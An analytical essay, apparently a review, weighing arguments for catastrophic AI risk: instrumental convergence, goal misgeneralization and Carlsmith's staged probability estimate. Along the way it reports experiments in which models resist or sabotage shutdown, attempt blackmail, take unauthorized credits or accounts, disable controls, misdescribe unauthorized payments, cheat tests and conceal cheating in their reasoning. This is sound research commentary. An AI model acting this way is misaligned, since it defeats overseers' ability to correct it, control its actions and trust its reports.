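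The figure of three in four depends on strong assumptions. The agent has to place a fixed value on each state, then find the best plan and follow it, which no real system does reliably. Most importantly, the observer has to treat every assignment of rewards as equally likely. If training made it 90% likely that the agent valued room A most, going left would be best nine times in ten, however many rooms lay off the hallway. The general theorem drops the assumption of equal likelihood. It starts from whatever credences the observer has and counts the relabelings of them. But the count can be read as a probability only if the relabeled credences are as reasonable as the originals.

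### Thorstad's five challenges

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) raises five challenges to results like this one. He calls them premise shifting, designer neutrality, threat durability, the wise fool problem and amorality.

Premise shifting means proving one claim and relying on another. The theorem concerns keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, but the feared catastrophe involves taking power away from people. Turner and colleagues define an agent as having power if it is well placed to achieve its goals, whatever they are. An agent that wanted to save the whales could have a lot of power in this sense without harming anyone. Resistance to shutdown would make a hostile system harder to stop, but it doesn't explain why the system would be hostile.

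Designer neutrality means assuming almost nothing about the people who build the system. Thorstad uses a 2015 model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares to illustrate the problem with this assumption. In the model, the universe is divided into separate regions, and the agent strips resources from any region it doesn't care about. It also strips resources from a region it does care about if it can gain more elsewhere. An agent that cares little about the region where humans live would therefore ruin it. But the designers could make the agent care a lot about that region, and the same mathematics then implies that it would bring in resources from everywhere else.

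In the 2026 paper, Thorstad adds an example. He could help an old lady across the street or rob her, and he would much rather help. If someone swapped the values he places on the two outcomes, he would rob her. Adding blackmail and murder to his options increases the number of swaps that end in a crime, but it hardly makes him more likely to commit one. That likelihood depends on how he acquired his values, and the theorem doesn't model how agents acquire theirs. Defenders can answer that developers may not be able to instill good values in an AI system as reliably as an upbringing does in most people. That may be true, but it is a claim about training that the theorem doesn't support.

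A threat is durable if no easy fix would remove it. Thorstad imagines replacing the off state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can never leave, where it does something harmless like counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere, so by the same theorem most rewards favor going there. In the example with the doors, splitting room A into ten identical rooms would make going left best 10 times in 13. Turner and colleagues could accept this, in which case Dreamland solves the problem. Or they could object that a sophisticated agent would treat ten identical rooms as one. Thorstad sympathizes with the objection, but points out that it also undermines the original argument, which relied on counting states.

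This challenge is the most serious, because it shows that the ratio depends on how the modeler divides up the world. A defender can still say that a working system has more varied futures open to it than one that is off, while a goal is unlikely to be about the differences between ten ways of counting sheep. That seems right, and it preserves the rough idea that most goals favor staying on, but it doesn't justify the figure of three in four or any other figure.

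The wise fool problem and amorality concern the kind of agent in the models. According to Thorstad, the models assume an agent clever enough to defeat humanity, yet represent its thinking with simple forms of reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) that don't adequately describe even human thought. They also leave out moral understanding, although existing language models reproduce many human moral judgments. He asked GPT-4o to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would give every living person tumors to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is evidence that GPT-4o understands the moral objection, but weaker evidence about what it would do if it had the means to act. Thorstad accepts that understanding morality is different from being motivated by it, but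 asks for an argument that the motivation would be missing.

### What follows if nothing is known about the goals

The philosopher Dmitri Gallow examined how much instrumental convergence follows if we know nothing about an agent's desires, which he treated as a random sample from all possible desires. According to Thorstad, Gallow found that only a few means are convergent: keeping options open, keeping one's current goals, and leaving less of the future to chance. Power over others isn't among them. Gallow also argues that disempowering humans might close off options, since it would leave fewer agents to interact with.

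Bales and colleagues object that the goals of real AI systems won't be a random sample, because human intentions, training data and technical limits will constrain them. This objection weakens Gallow's reassurance as well as the original thesis. Averages over all possible goals will understate the danger if training tends to produce goals for which power is unusually useful, and overstate it if training tends to produce modest goals.

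Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more favorable to the thesis. He too imagines an agent with random goals, and assumes that it maximizes expected utility, where utility measures how well an outcome satisfies those goals. He also assumes that no outcome is more likely than another to be the one the agent prefers, that no set of preferences is ruled out in advance, and that the agent isn't indifferent to everything. He defines power by what an agent can bring about. Tarsney proves that if one position lets the agent produce every probability distribution over outcomes that another does, and some extra ones, the agent is more likely to choose the first. If the first position extends the possibilities in every direction, the agent chooses it with probability 1, and will accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to reach it.

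Survival roughly fits this description. An agent that survives can always do nothing, which has much the same effect as being dead, and it can usually do other things too. Free information also fits, because an agent can ignore whatever it learns. The case for resources such as money or computing power is looser, because it assumes that they help with any goal.

Gallow objects that some definitions of power make it trivially true that power is worth having. Tarsney admits that his results are elementary and that real choices rarely take the form they assume. An AI system that seized a data center would gain computing power but lose its developers' cooperation, so it could do some new things but no longer do some old ones. Nobody could say which position it would prefer without knowing its goals. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) similarly notes that even if staying on helps with one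 of an agent's goals, it may not help with all of its goals taken together.

Tarsney finds that the thesis predicts more when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. Absolute power includes every option that a lesser position would offer, which largely removes the problem of comparing gains and losses. The thesis is therefore more informative about systems capable of taking over the world, which nobody can safely test, than about the systems researchers can study now. Tarsney doesn't say how much weight the wider argument for catastrophe deserves, partly because he thinks it's unclear how hard it will be to train unwanted tendencies out of AI systems.

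### The reply that a small effect is enough

Some defenders don't need a strong version of the thesis. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne argued that developers may well fail to align extremely powerful AI, meaning to give it goals compatible with human ones. Rory Svarc replied that instrumental convergence isn't enough to make destructive conflict likely, since countries seek power and have conflicting goals but don't usually wipe one another out. Cappelen and colleagues respond that countries are kept in check by deterrence, which requires some balance of strength that humanity might not have against a superintelligent system. They are also considering a span of thousands of years, during which even countries might destroy one another.

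They concede that the exact force of the convergence argument is still under investigation, but say that convergence needs only to lower the probability of successful alignment by "a few percentage points". They break the question into how likely an AI is to seek power and self-preservation, how likely humans are to treat it very badly, and how likely a catastrophe would be if both happened. They argue that bad treatment matters because an AI would have more to gain from resisting developers who constantly destroyed, replaced and frustrated it.

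Suppose that the thesis lowers the chance of successful alignment from 90% to 87%. The smallness charge doesn't apply to a change of three percentage points, but the groundlessness charge still does, because the figure and the three estimates behind it are judgments. Anyone who replies this way also gives up the claim that most agents would seek power. Instrumental convergence becomes one consideration among several, and most of the case for expecting alignment to fail has to come from elsewhere.

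### Whether AI systems want anything

Gowers used to reject the argument at its first step. In a conversation with Yudkowsky in January 2025, his main objection was that an AI could want to kill us only if it had wants, and it wasn't clear that it would have any. He now calls his earlier arguments "layer-1", meaning that they come to mind first and already have well-known answers.

Gowers's later position depends on how he defines "wants". In *Anthropomorphize AI, but first learn what 'AI wants' means*, Cheung quotes him as using the word for "outward behaviour that it is reasonable to think of as fulfilling aims" that result from training. Gowers puts the probability that AI has wants in this sense at "basically 100%". Cheung compares this usage to saying that a cat scratching at the door wants to come in, without asking what the cat feels.

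The definition sensibly leaves out consciousness, since a system can do damage without having feelings. But a want in this sense may last only as long as one task. Instrumental convergence causes trouble only if an AI's aims persist across situations and extend far enough into the future to make survival and resources worth pursuing. Gowers accordingly treats whether AI would want to kill us as a separate question.

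Researchers similarly disagree about whether advanced AI has to have goals at all. As Bales and colleagues report, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith argues that goals make a system better at complex tasks, so developers may build them in or training may produce them unintentionally. The engineer Eric Drexler thinks people can and should build advanced systems without goals. The spread of AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, supports Carlsmith's view of what developers will choose to build, but it doesn't settle how lasting the agents' goals are.

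### Experiments on self-preservation

In 2025 Palisade Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behavior, studied how language models respond when a shutdown threatens to interrupt their work on simple math problems. Some models sabotaged the shutdown mechanism to finish. According to *Existential Indifference* (2026), the rate of resistance reached 97% even under explicit instructions not to interfere. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) reports large differences between companies' models, with xAI's Grok 4 resisting most. These differences suggest that the resistance comes from training choices, since a tendency that came simply from having goals should vary less.

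The best-supported rival explanation is confusion about the instructions. A model told to finish a set of problems and to allow a shutdown may treat the problems as the user's real priority. In a July 2025 follow-up, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda found that this ambiguity could explain much of the behavior. Role-play is another possibility. Cappelen and colleagues cite a report that the model Claude tried to blackmail its supervisor to prevent its own shutdown. Researchers have found similar behavior in fictional corporate scenarios, where a model may be playing the role the story seems to call for.

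*Existential Indifference* describes a newer test that avoids the confusion about instructions. A model decides whether to replace one piece of software with another. In one version the model is the software already in use, and in the other it is the replacement. The researchers infer a bias toward self-preservation if the model invents costs of switching when it would be replaced but dismisses the same costs when it would be the replacement. Ambiguous wording would presumably affect both versions alike, so it can't easily explain a difference between them.

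*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) is the most careful of these experiments. It tested ten language models on seven realistic office and computing tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. Each task had eight versions, and in most of them the shortcut broke the rules. In one task, the model had to keep a cloud service from slowing down for lack of budget, and could take credits from another team without the finance department's approval. Other shortcuts involved using someone else's account, disabling the controls that were about to end a job, and hiding notes for future sessions. Each model attempted every version three times, for a total of 1,680 runs.

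The models took the shortcut in 86 of them, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it. In the standard version, which forbade the shortcut but left the official procedure open, the models took it 4 times out of 210. When the researchers blocked the official procedure, this rose to 37 out of 210. Telling the models that the task was critical made no difference, and adding talk of an existential threat made almost none.

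One comparison directly tests the idea behind instrumental convergence. The rules permitted the shortcut in two of the versions, but it helped with the task in only one of them. The models took it in about 8% of runs when it helped and about 0.5% when it didn't, which is good evidence that they used it as a means to an end.

Confusion about the rules explains less here than in the shutdown tests. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found that 83 of the 86 cases were clear attempts to get the task done. In 74 of those the model had tried the official procedure first, and in 69 it had opened the relevant rules before acting. Some models then gave a false account of what they had done. One Gemini model described an unauthorized payment as a "finance-approved credit transfer". That description doesn't prove that the model meant to deceive anyone. But a model can read a rule and still break it, which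 is a reason to be careful with Thorstad's appeal to moral understanding. Only 11 transcripts contained clear signs that a model suspected a test, though a model might suspect one without mentioning it.

A small follow-up with the Gemini models is also relevant to whether the threat will last. When the official procedure was blocked, the models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. Reminding them of the policy reduced this to 4 of 18, as did giving them an approved way to report that they were stuck. These simple fixes helped a lot but didn't eliminate the problem.

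These results support the claim that AI systems sometimes break rules when doing so is useful. They don't show different final goals leading to the same means, because the users supplied the goals, and the researchers found no direct evidence of coherent planning against users' interests. A person who expects AI to remain harmless could also have predicted that models would occasionally cut corners on assigned tasks. The likelihood ratio for the hypothesis that AI would try to disempower humanity is therefore not far above 1.

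### The incidents of 2026

A similar pattern has since appeared outside the laboratory. In July 2026 OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on a cybersecurity benchmark. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its tasks were impossible by mistake, according to Cheung's account of an investigation by the AI safety organizations METR and Redwood Research. OpenAI had trained the agents to be very persistent, and some of those given impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. Their unauthorized actions became known as the Hugging Face incident, after a company that hosts AI models.

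Gowers thinks that this incident and many others like it show beyond reasonable doubt that AI can have wants of the general kind people worried about. That is hard to dispute on his definition of wanting. The agents behaved much like the models whose official procedure the researchers had blocked, but on a far larger scale and with real consequences. However, they were pursuing success on the benchmark, and their persistence came from training designed to produce it. The incident shows that an assigned goal can lead to seriously harmful behavior, but it is weaker evidence that agents seek power whatever their goals.

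Arepo (2026), a pseudonymous forum writer, goes further in *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, arguing that the thesis may be too vague to have made any real predictions and criticizing people who have used it to interpret the Hugging Face incident. The complaint has some merit. If the agents had given up, a defender could have said that their goals were too weak or too short-term for the thesis to apply, so their persistence is weak evidence for the thesis by itself. The complaint applies less to the experiment with useful and useless shortcuts, because there the idea of instrumental behavior implied a difference that might not have appeared.

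### Mechanism, tendency or assumption

Instrumental convergence is a mechanism only for agents with a lasting goal, a real chance of near-absolute power and little concern for what humans would lose. According to the thesis, such an agent seeks power because power is useful for reaching its goal. Researchers can test a weak form of this link by varying how useful a forbidden means is and observing how the agent's behavior changes.

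Nobody has shown that it is also a tendency of AI systems in general. A claim about what most goals would lead to depends on how we count goals, and Dreamland shows how easily the count changes. Anyone who applies the thesis to advanced AI without saying what goals the AI will have is therefore assuming that training will leave at least some powerful systems with goals of the dangerous sort. Two people could accept all of these theorems and experiments, yet one could put the chance that an advanced system would try to disempower humanity at 1% and the other at 50%, because they expect training to give it different goals.

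## Goal misgeneralization: how training can produce the wrong goal

Developers train a modern AI system by choosing examples or rewards, and training adjusts the system until it performs well by that standard. They don't write a goal into it directly. Goal misgeneralization occurs when a trained system keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues a goal other than the intended one. Arguments for catastrophic risk often rely on it because it would explain how a powerful system could end up with a dangerous goal that nobody chose.

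### How several goals fit the same training

Suppose a developer uses reinforcement learning to train an agent to fetch a coin in a video game, and the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level. The developer can reward only what the agent does. In these levels, an agent that aims for the coin and an agent that simply goes right behave the same way and earn the same reward, so the rewards can't favor either goal. Which goal the agent learns depends on what its neural network picks up most easily, and partly on chance. The difference shows only when somebody moves the coin, and an agent that learned to go right runs past it instead of changing course.

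Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give two conditions for this kind of failure. The training must be varied enough to produce solid skills, since otherwise the agent will act incompetently in a new setting. There must also be a substitute goal that is correlated with the intended one during training but not later. They regard both conditions as easy to meet. Whether the agent learns the substitute depends mostly on whether it is easier to learn than the intended goal, for example because it involves simpler features or provides more frequent feedback. They compare this to evolution, which selected humans for leaving descendants but produced people who care more about food and love.

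*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) uses the word "goal" loosely. A system's behavior is consistent with a goal if it amounts to performing some task well, whether or not the system represents the goal internally or wants to reach it. This makes the definition easy to apply, but it also means that a goal such as "go right" may be little more than a habit.

### The difference from a badly chosen reward

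Training can also go wrong because developers reward the wrong thing. Bales and colleagues describe a system whose developers wanted it to win a boat race but rewarded it for scoring points. It scored very well by steering in circles and collecting points indefinitely, and it never won. This differs from the failure of a coin-fetching agent that runs past the coin, which scores badly because it learned something other than what the developer correctly rewarded.

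The two faults need different fixes. The boat's developers have to rewrite the reward, while the developer of the coin-fetching agent could keep the reward and change the levels. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that both faults can occur in the same system.

A system may also fail in a new setting because it is incompetent, and developers usually respond by making it better at predicting and planning. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) warns that this can backfire if the system has learned the wrong goal, because it will then pursue that goal more competently.

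### The CoinRun experiment

Langosco and colleagues ran the coin experiment in a game called CoinRun, where the agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. They trained the agent on 100,000 automatically generated levels, with the coin always against the wall at the right-hand end, and then tested it with the coin in random places. The agent still handled the obstacles well, but it generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level.

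An agent that runs to the right will hit some coins by accident, so its success rate needs a baseline. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the training and tested the agent on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of them, compared with 55.50% for a crude program that kept moving right and jumped at random. The agent's small advantage may come entirely from avoiding hazards. In one level, the agent jumped up and down against the right-hand wall with the coin visible behind it.

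More varied training largely fixed the problem. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random position in 2% of the training levels, the agent ignored it far less often, and randomizing more levels helped further.

To find out what the original agent had learned, they also made the end wall passable. The agent went through it and kept going right in all 114 trials in which it reached the wall. Yet the part of the system that estimated future reward gave its highest values to positions just before the wall. The part that chose actions and the part that estimated reward had learned different substitutes for the coin, and no one could have told this from the agent's excellent performance in training.

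Researchers had predicted some of these failures. Barnett proposed a game of keys and chests in 2019, and Hubinger proposed a maze in 2020 with cheese always in the same corner. Langosco and colleagues built both. When they moved the cheese, the agent still went to the corner. In the other game, they rewarded the agent for opening chests and trained it where keys were scarce. When keys became plentiful, it collected far more than it could use. Critics ask for predictions like these, which could have failed. But researchers already knew that image classifiers often rely on misleading shortcuts, so many people who expect AI to stay harmless would have made the same predictions. The results are strong evidence that training can produce the wrong goal, but they do very little to show that the goal would be catastrophic.

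Shah and colleagues found a more striking case in an agent that other researchers had built. The agent had to visit colored spheres in an order it didn't know at the start, and in training it had a partner that always took the right route. At test time, the researchers gave it a partner that took a wrong route. The agent skillfully followed this partner around the obstacles and lost points for visiting spheres in the wrong order, although it could observe its losses. When the researchers turned its view upside down, it got stuck. Standing still or moving at random would usually have scored 0 or 1, so the agent's skill at following its partner made the result worse.

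Both experiments are now mainly of historical interest. Armstrong and colleagues later developed a method that identifies two candidate goals and asks a person to choose between pictures of them. With that one choice, and no new rewards from the game, their agent got the coin in 71.70% of the randomized levels. The method is proprietary, and they demonstrated it only in this game. Much of the research has since moved to language models, where a change in training can alter behavior in many settings at once.

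### Narrow training with broad effects

Developers often adapt a language model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

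In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found the same effect with bad advice on health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. After training on bad car advice, GPT-4o answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers had a similar effect on o3-mini, a model that reasons in writing before it answers. They also report that another team got misaligned answers 40% of the time from a model with 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

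The training examples here were bad to begin with, so this isn't a pure case of goal misgeneralization, but it involves the same ambiguity. A model can fit a set of bad car advice by giving bad advice about cars, or by behaving like the sort of character who would give it. Telling the two apart requires asking the model about other subjects.

Wang and colleagues think something like the second happens. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into patterns that people can try to interpret. One pattern, which they call a "toxic persona", was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and weakening it suppressed such answers in the fine-tuned models. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) did similar experiments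 on four open models. Strengthening a single pattern produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. When they searched a million web documents for text associated with these patterns, they found many stories about villains and domination.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute this account. They measured how close each of 822 test questions was to the fine-tuning examples in the original model's internal activity. Closer questions got more malicious answers from the fine-tuned model, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and malice across 12 combinations of model and training data. Models that were only told to play an evil character showed no such pattern. The same training content also had about half the effect, on average, when written as code instead of advice.

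If Li and colleagues are right, developers could predict much of the damage before training. Their result also makes it less likely that these models have acquired a single malicious goal, since such a goal shouldn't fade as questions become less like the training examples. The experiments on internal patterns do show some broad tendencies, but a model can tend to talk like a villain without planning to do harm.

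The size and robustness of the effect remain uncertain. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced it but found it very sensitive to superficial features of the data, such as answer length. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that the measured rate can change substantially when researchers score the same answers with a different judge or threshold. Wang and colleagues also trained GPT-4o on real human mistakes instead of synthetic bad advice. After they excluded versions of the model that had become incoherent, less than 1% of the answers were misaligned. The strongest results therefore come from training data that a careful developer would probably not use on purpose.

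### Learned cheating

Cheating is a more realistic source of trouble because ordinary training can reward it by accident. A model that writes code may learn to pass a test by tampering with it, which researchers call reward hacking. The initial fault is in the reward, as it was with the boat. Goal misgeneralization occurs if the model then misbehaves in settings where nobody rewarded cheating.

MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2025 that this had happened to models that learned to cheat in the company's training environments. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute tried to reproduce the result with models and tools that anyone can inspect. They trained four models on programming problems with deliberate loopholes. When the instructions described the loopholes but told the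 models not to use them, all four learned to cheat in most of the training set-ups.

The wider effects were much less consistent. Under those instructions, the runs with the clearest misbehavior had overall misalignment rates of 4.0% to 6.4%. In a second set-up, the models learned about the loopholes from synthetic documents before training on problems. The two Olmo models then cheated reliably, and their overall misalignment rates ranged from 5.7% to 12.8%. Most of the increase came from one test, which checked whether the model would frame a colleague. The rate on that test reached 65% in one run, while no other test exceeded 15% in that set-up. The largest model, GPT-OSS-120B, showed little change under the first set-up and became less misaligned when the researchers combined the two.

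Wang and colleagues also got a mixed result. A version of o3-mini trained with a weak grader was cheating about 80% of the time by the end of training. It scored 0% on their main misalignment test, which looked for obvious malice, as did a version trained with a strict grader. But the cheating model was more likely than the strictly graded one to give confident answers that would have required tools it didn't have, and to remove safety checks to improve its performance.

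Cheating can also spread without any further training. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, most based on the model GPT-5.6 Luna. The agents worked on programming problems with one faulty test, which they could pass only by breaking the rules. Only 7% of agents working alone did so. In teams that shared a record of earlier work, 94% broke the rules after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those who had seen only honest work. Results varied widely across other companies' models and other versions. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could have copied an accepted cheat.

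Some of this behavior carried over to new problems. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, even though that problem's record was empty, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate fell to 39%. In networks of 256 agents, all 3,055 agents that attempted a second problem followed the rules.

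Vaid's agents probably treated the accepted cheat as permission, or as a method that worked, so we don't need to assume they had acquired a lasting goal. The results are still a serious problem for safety testing, because a developer who tested these agents one at a time would have seen mostly honest work and might have concluded that they had learned to follow the rules.

### How well the remedies work

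The simplest remedy is more training on good examples. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code, then trained it on about 120 examples of secure code. This lowered its misalignment score to 0.1%. Training on good health advice, which was unrelated to the original problem, lowered it to 0.5%. Rao and colleagues are more doubtful about such quick recoveries, which largely disappeared in their own experiments once they controlled for answer length.

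In another remedy, inoculation prompting, the developer adds an instruction during training that explicitly asks for the bad behavior, then removes it before the model is used. The instruction gives the model a narrow context for the behavior, so the training has less effect elsewhere. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that the line "You are a malicious, evil assistant" substantially reduced emergent misalignment in three settings. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) applies a related idea at an earlier stage of training. This method cut misaligned answers on topics the bad examples didn't cover from 41% to 17%.

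The behavior can still come back, however. In one experiment in *Conditional misalignment* (2026), inoculation reduced misaligned answers from 11% to 2% under ordinary conditions, but certain prompts raised the rate to 13%. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) finds that the prompts that bring most of the behavior back tend to produce internal activity in the model similar to that produced by the inoculating instruction. It also cites evidence that mixing good examples into the training data, or adding them afterwards, can leave similar hidden triggers.

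These remedies are useful, and developers should use them. But a model that behaves well until it meets a cue nobody tested is much like the CoinRun agent, which appeared to pursue the coin until the coin was moved.

### The counting argument

None of these experiments shows how likely training is to give a highly capable system a dangerous goal. Some defenders try to estimate this likelihood by counting possible goals. The forum post *counting arguments in ai safety* gives the general form of their argument: if a process draws from a space with many more Xs than Ys, we should expect an X unless we have a strong reason to expect a Y. Applied to goals, the argument is that very many would produce good behavior in training but only a few of those are safe, so training will probably produce an unsafe one.

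Belrose and Pope criticize a version of this argument in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024). Carlsmith had presented it in a report on "scheming", in which an AI pretends to share its developers' aims while planning to gain power. A scheming AI could have almost any ultimate goal, whereas an AI that isn't scheming must have a benign one, so there seem to be far more possible schemers than non-schemers.

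Belrose and Pope reply that the same argument would prove that neural networks don't work. For any set of training examples, vastly more possible networks fit those examples but fail on new ones than succeed on both. Yet trained networks usually do well on new examples. The mistake is to treat every possible network as equally likely. One participant in the later debate pointed out that if a coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 flips, almost every possible guess about its bias is wrong, but we can still be confident that the bias is close to 60%.

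The CoinRun results support the critics here. When 2% of the coins in training were placed randomly, countless strange rules would still have fit the training data, and most of those rules would have failed elsewhere. The agents mostly learned to get the coin anyway, presumably because that rule was simpler.

Defenders answer that they can weight each goal by how readily training would find it, instead of equally, and they believe most of the weight would still fall on goals people wouldn't want. Critics ask why the same reasoning doesn't rule out things that already work, such as speech synthesis, or assistants that follow instructions in languages almost absent from their fine-tuning. Defenders also reply that networks tended to memorize their training data until researchers found ways to prevent it, and that nobody yet has an equivalent method for preventing scheming.

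The critics have the stronger argument. Once a defender assigns weights to possible goals, those weights determine the answer, and nobody has measured them for advanced AI. The historical reply has some force, but it changes the question to how hard a solution will be to find, and counting goals can't answer that.

Most of the evidence that networks generalize well comes from new examples that resemble the training examples, so it doesn't show that training will probably produce the intended goal. The CoinRun agent also did very well on new levels, as long as the coin was at the end. A system that gains far more power than it ever had in training faces a much bigger change, and its record on familiar tasks is weak evidence of what it would do then.

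### Whether developers would notice

A more practical objection is that the failures in games were easy to see and easy to fix. Anyone watching CoinRun could tell the agent was missing the coin. In another experiment by Shah and colleagues, an agent trained in short games kept collecting shields after all the monsters had gone. Training it in games four times as long solved the problem.

These fixes worked because the researchers knew what to vary. They had created the ambiguity in CoinRun, so they knew that moving the coin would resolve it. Even then, the agent in the maze kept using location as a guide until Langosco and colleagues moved the cheese around within quite a large part of the maze. Developers of a general-purpose system don't have a list of the goals it might have confused, and they can't safely give it a real opportunity to seize power to see what happens.

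Defenders add that a sufficiently capable system might hide that it has the wrong goal. If it understood that its developers would correct it, it would have a reason to behave well until they no longer could. Bales and colleagues call this deceptive alignment. It would defeat the usual remedy of testing and retraining, but it requires a system that already has a lasting goal and can tell when it is safe to act on it.

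There is some evidence that a model's written reasoning can hide what it is doing. Golechha and colleagues found that a common training penalty, which keeps a model close to its original behavior, led some models to cheat while writing as if they were solving the problem honestly. They suspect this reflects memorized tricks. The finding is a warning for anyone who relies on reading a model's reasoning, but it isn't evidence of a plan to deceive.

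Developers also can't count on larger models to behave better. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained 11 models of different sizes on a flawed reward, the satisfaction of simulated users, half of whom preferred harmful or biased answers. Larger models exploited those users less when acting as therapists (a correlation of −0.84 between size and exploitation) but more when giving general advice (+0.81). Most of the existing safety tests the researchers examined didn't predict which models would behave harmfully. The largest model had only 14 billion parameters, so the experiment can't show what happens in the most capable systems.

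### Which steps have been observed

Researchers have observed every step of the basic mechanism in small agents. More than one goal fit the same rewards, the agents learned the wrong one, and the error became visible when the setting changed. In language models, researchers have found that narrow training can change behavior on unrelated subjects, that cheating sometimes carries over into other misconduct, and that remedies work under some conditions but not others. Given this evidence, it is almost certain that training can produce unintended behavior that developers' tests don't reveal.

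The argument for catastrophe also requires a system that has a lasting, dangerous goal and is capable of taking control, and nobody has observed such a system. The goal "go right" affected behavior only within a level of a game, and most tests of emergent misalignment measure answers to separate questions rather than whether a model pursues one aim over weeks.

The experiments therefore don't establish how likely training is to produce a lasting, dangerous goal. A 12.8% rate on a set of misalignment tests isn't a 12.8% chance that an advanced system will try to disempower humanity. The evidence would be much stronger if researchers found a capable model pursuing the same unassigned goal across unrelated tasks, despite ordinary efforts to train it away. Defenders should lower their estimates if careful searches of increasingly capable models kept finding only local habits that developers could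 remove. They should lower them by less if those models could recognize the tests.

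## Multiplying the stages: from premises to a probability

Defenders make a staged estimate by multiplying the probabilities of the steps towards catastrophe. Several people have published theirs in full, so anyone can redo the calculation with different numbers.

### The chain rule

The multiplication relies on the chain rule of probability. For two events, it is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

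Suppose a student has a 50% chance of passing each of two exams, but a 90% chance of passing the second if they pass the first. The chance of passing both is 0.5 × 0.9, or 45%. Multiplying 0.5 by 0.5 would give 25%, which is correct only if the two results are unrelated. A third exam adds a third factor, the chance of passing it after passing the first two, and so on for any number of steps.

The multiplication rule is exact and doesn't assume that the steps are independent, so disputes about staged estimates are nearly always about the inputs. The probability for a late step applies to a world where every earlier step has already happened, and that world may be very unlike ours. Someone who thinks an AI takeover is unlikely could still think it quite likely in a world where AI systems have already escaped control and done enormous damage.

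### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, made the best-known staged estimate of this kind while working at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization that had asked him to investigate AI risk. He considers only disasters in which AI systems seek power that nobody meant them to have, and only those that happen by 2070, a date he chose because many of his readers should live to see it. He gives a probability for each of six premises, assuming that the ones above it are true:

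1. Feasibility, 65%. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, military strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they understand what they could gain from power over people.
2. Incentives, 80%. People have strong reasons to build such systems.
3. Alignment difficulty, 40%. It is much harder to build systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than to build systems that will, but that still look attractive to use.
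4. Serious harm, 65%. Some systems in use do seek power in unintended ways, and together they cause more than $1 trillion of damage.
5. Disempowerment, 40%. This power-seeking grows until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. Catastrophe, 95%. That loss is an existential catastrophe.

The product is

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051

or about 5%. Stopping earlier gives other useful figures. By this route, Carlsmith puts the chance of trillion-dollar damage at about 13.5% and the chance of permanent disempowerment at 5.4%.

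He gives reasons for each number. His doubt about incentives is mainly that collections of specialized systems might do most of the work people want done. On alignment, he expects it to be very hard to build a system that would never seek power in any situation, because developers select systems by their behavior without controlling or understanding their goals. But a system only has to behave well in the situations it meets, and he thinks that training strongly against visible power-seeking might help a lot. He also expects ordinary testing to catch many problems, unless the systems deceive their developers.

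The later premises depend more on people. Carlsmith expects smaller accidents to give warning before a trillion-dollar one, and companies and governments have good reasons to respond. But he is pessimistic about international cooperation and expects the least careful developers to put pressure on the rest. He compares a trillion dollars of damage to about six Hurricane Katrinas, which is far less than the loss of all human power. He says he hasn't thought much about the last premise. It would be false if, for example, the AI systems that took over created a good future.

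Instrumental convergence and goal misgeneralization matter most for the alignment and harm premises. They help much less with the disempowerment premise, which depends on how well governments and companies would respond to a disaster as well as on how capable the systems are. An argument can therefore include a well-studied mechanism and still rely on political guesswork for its final premise.

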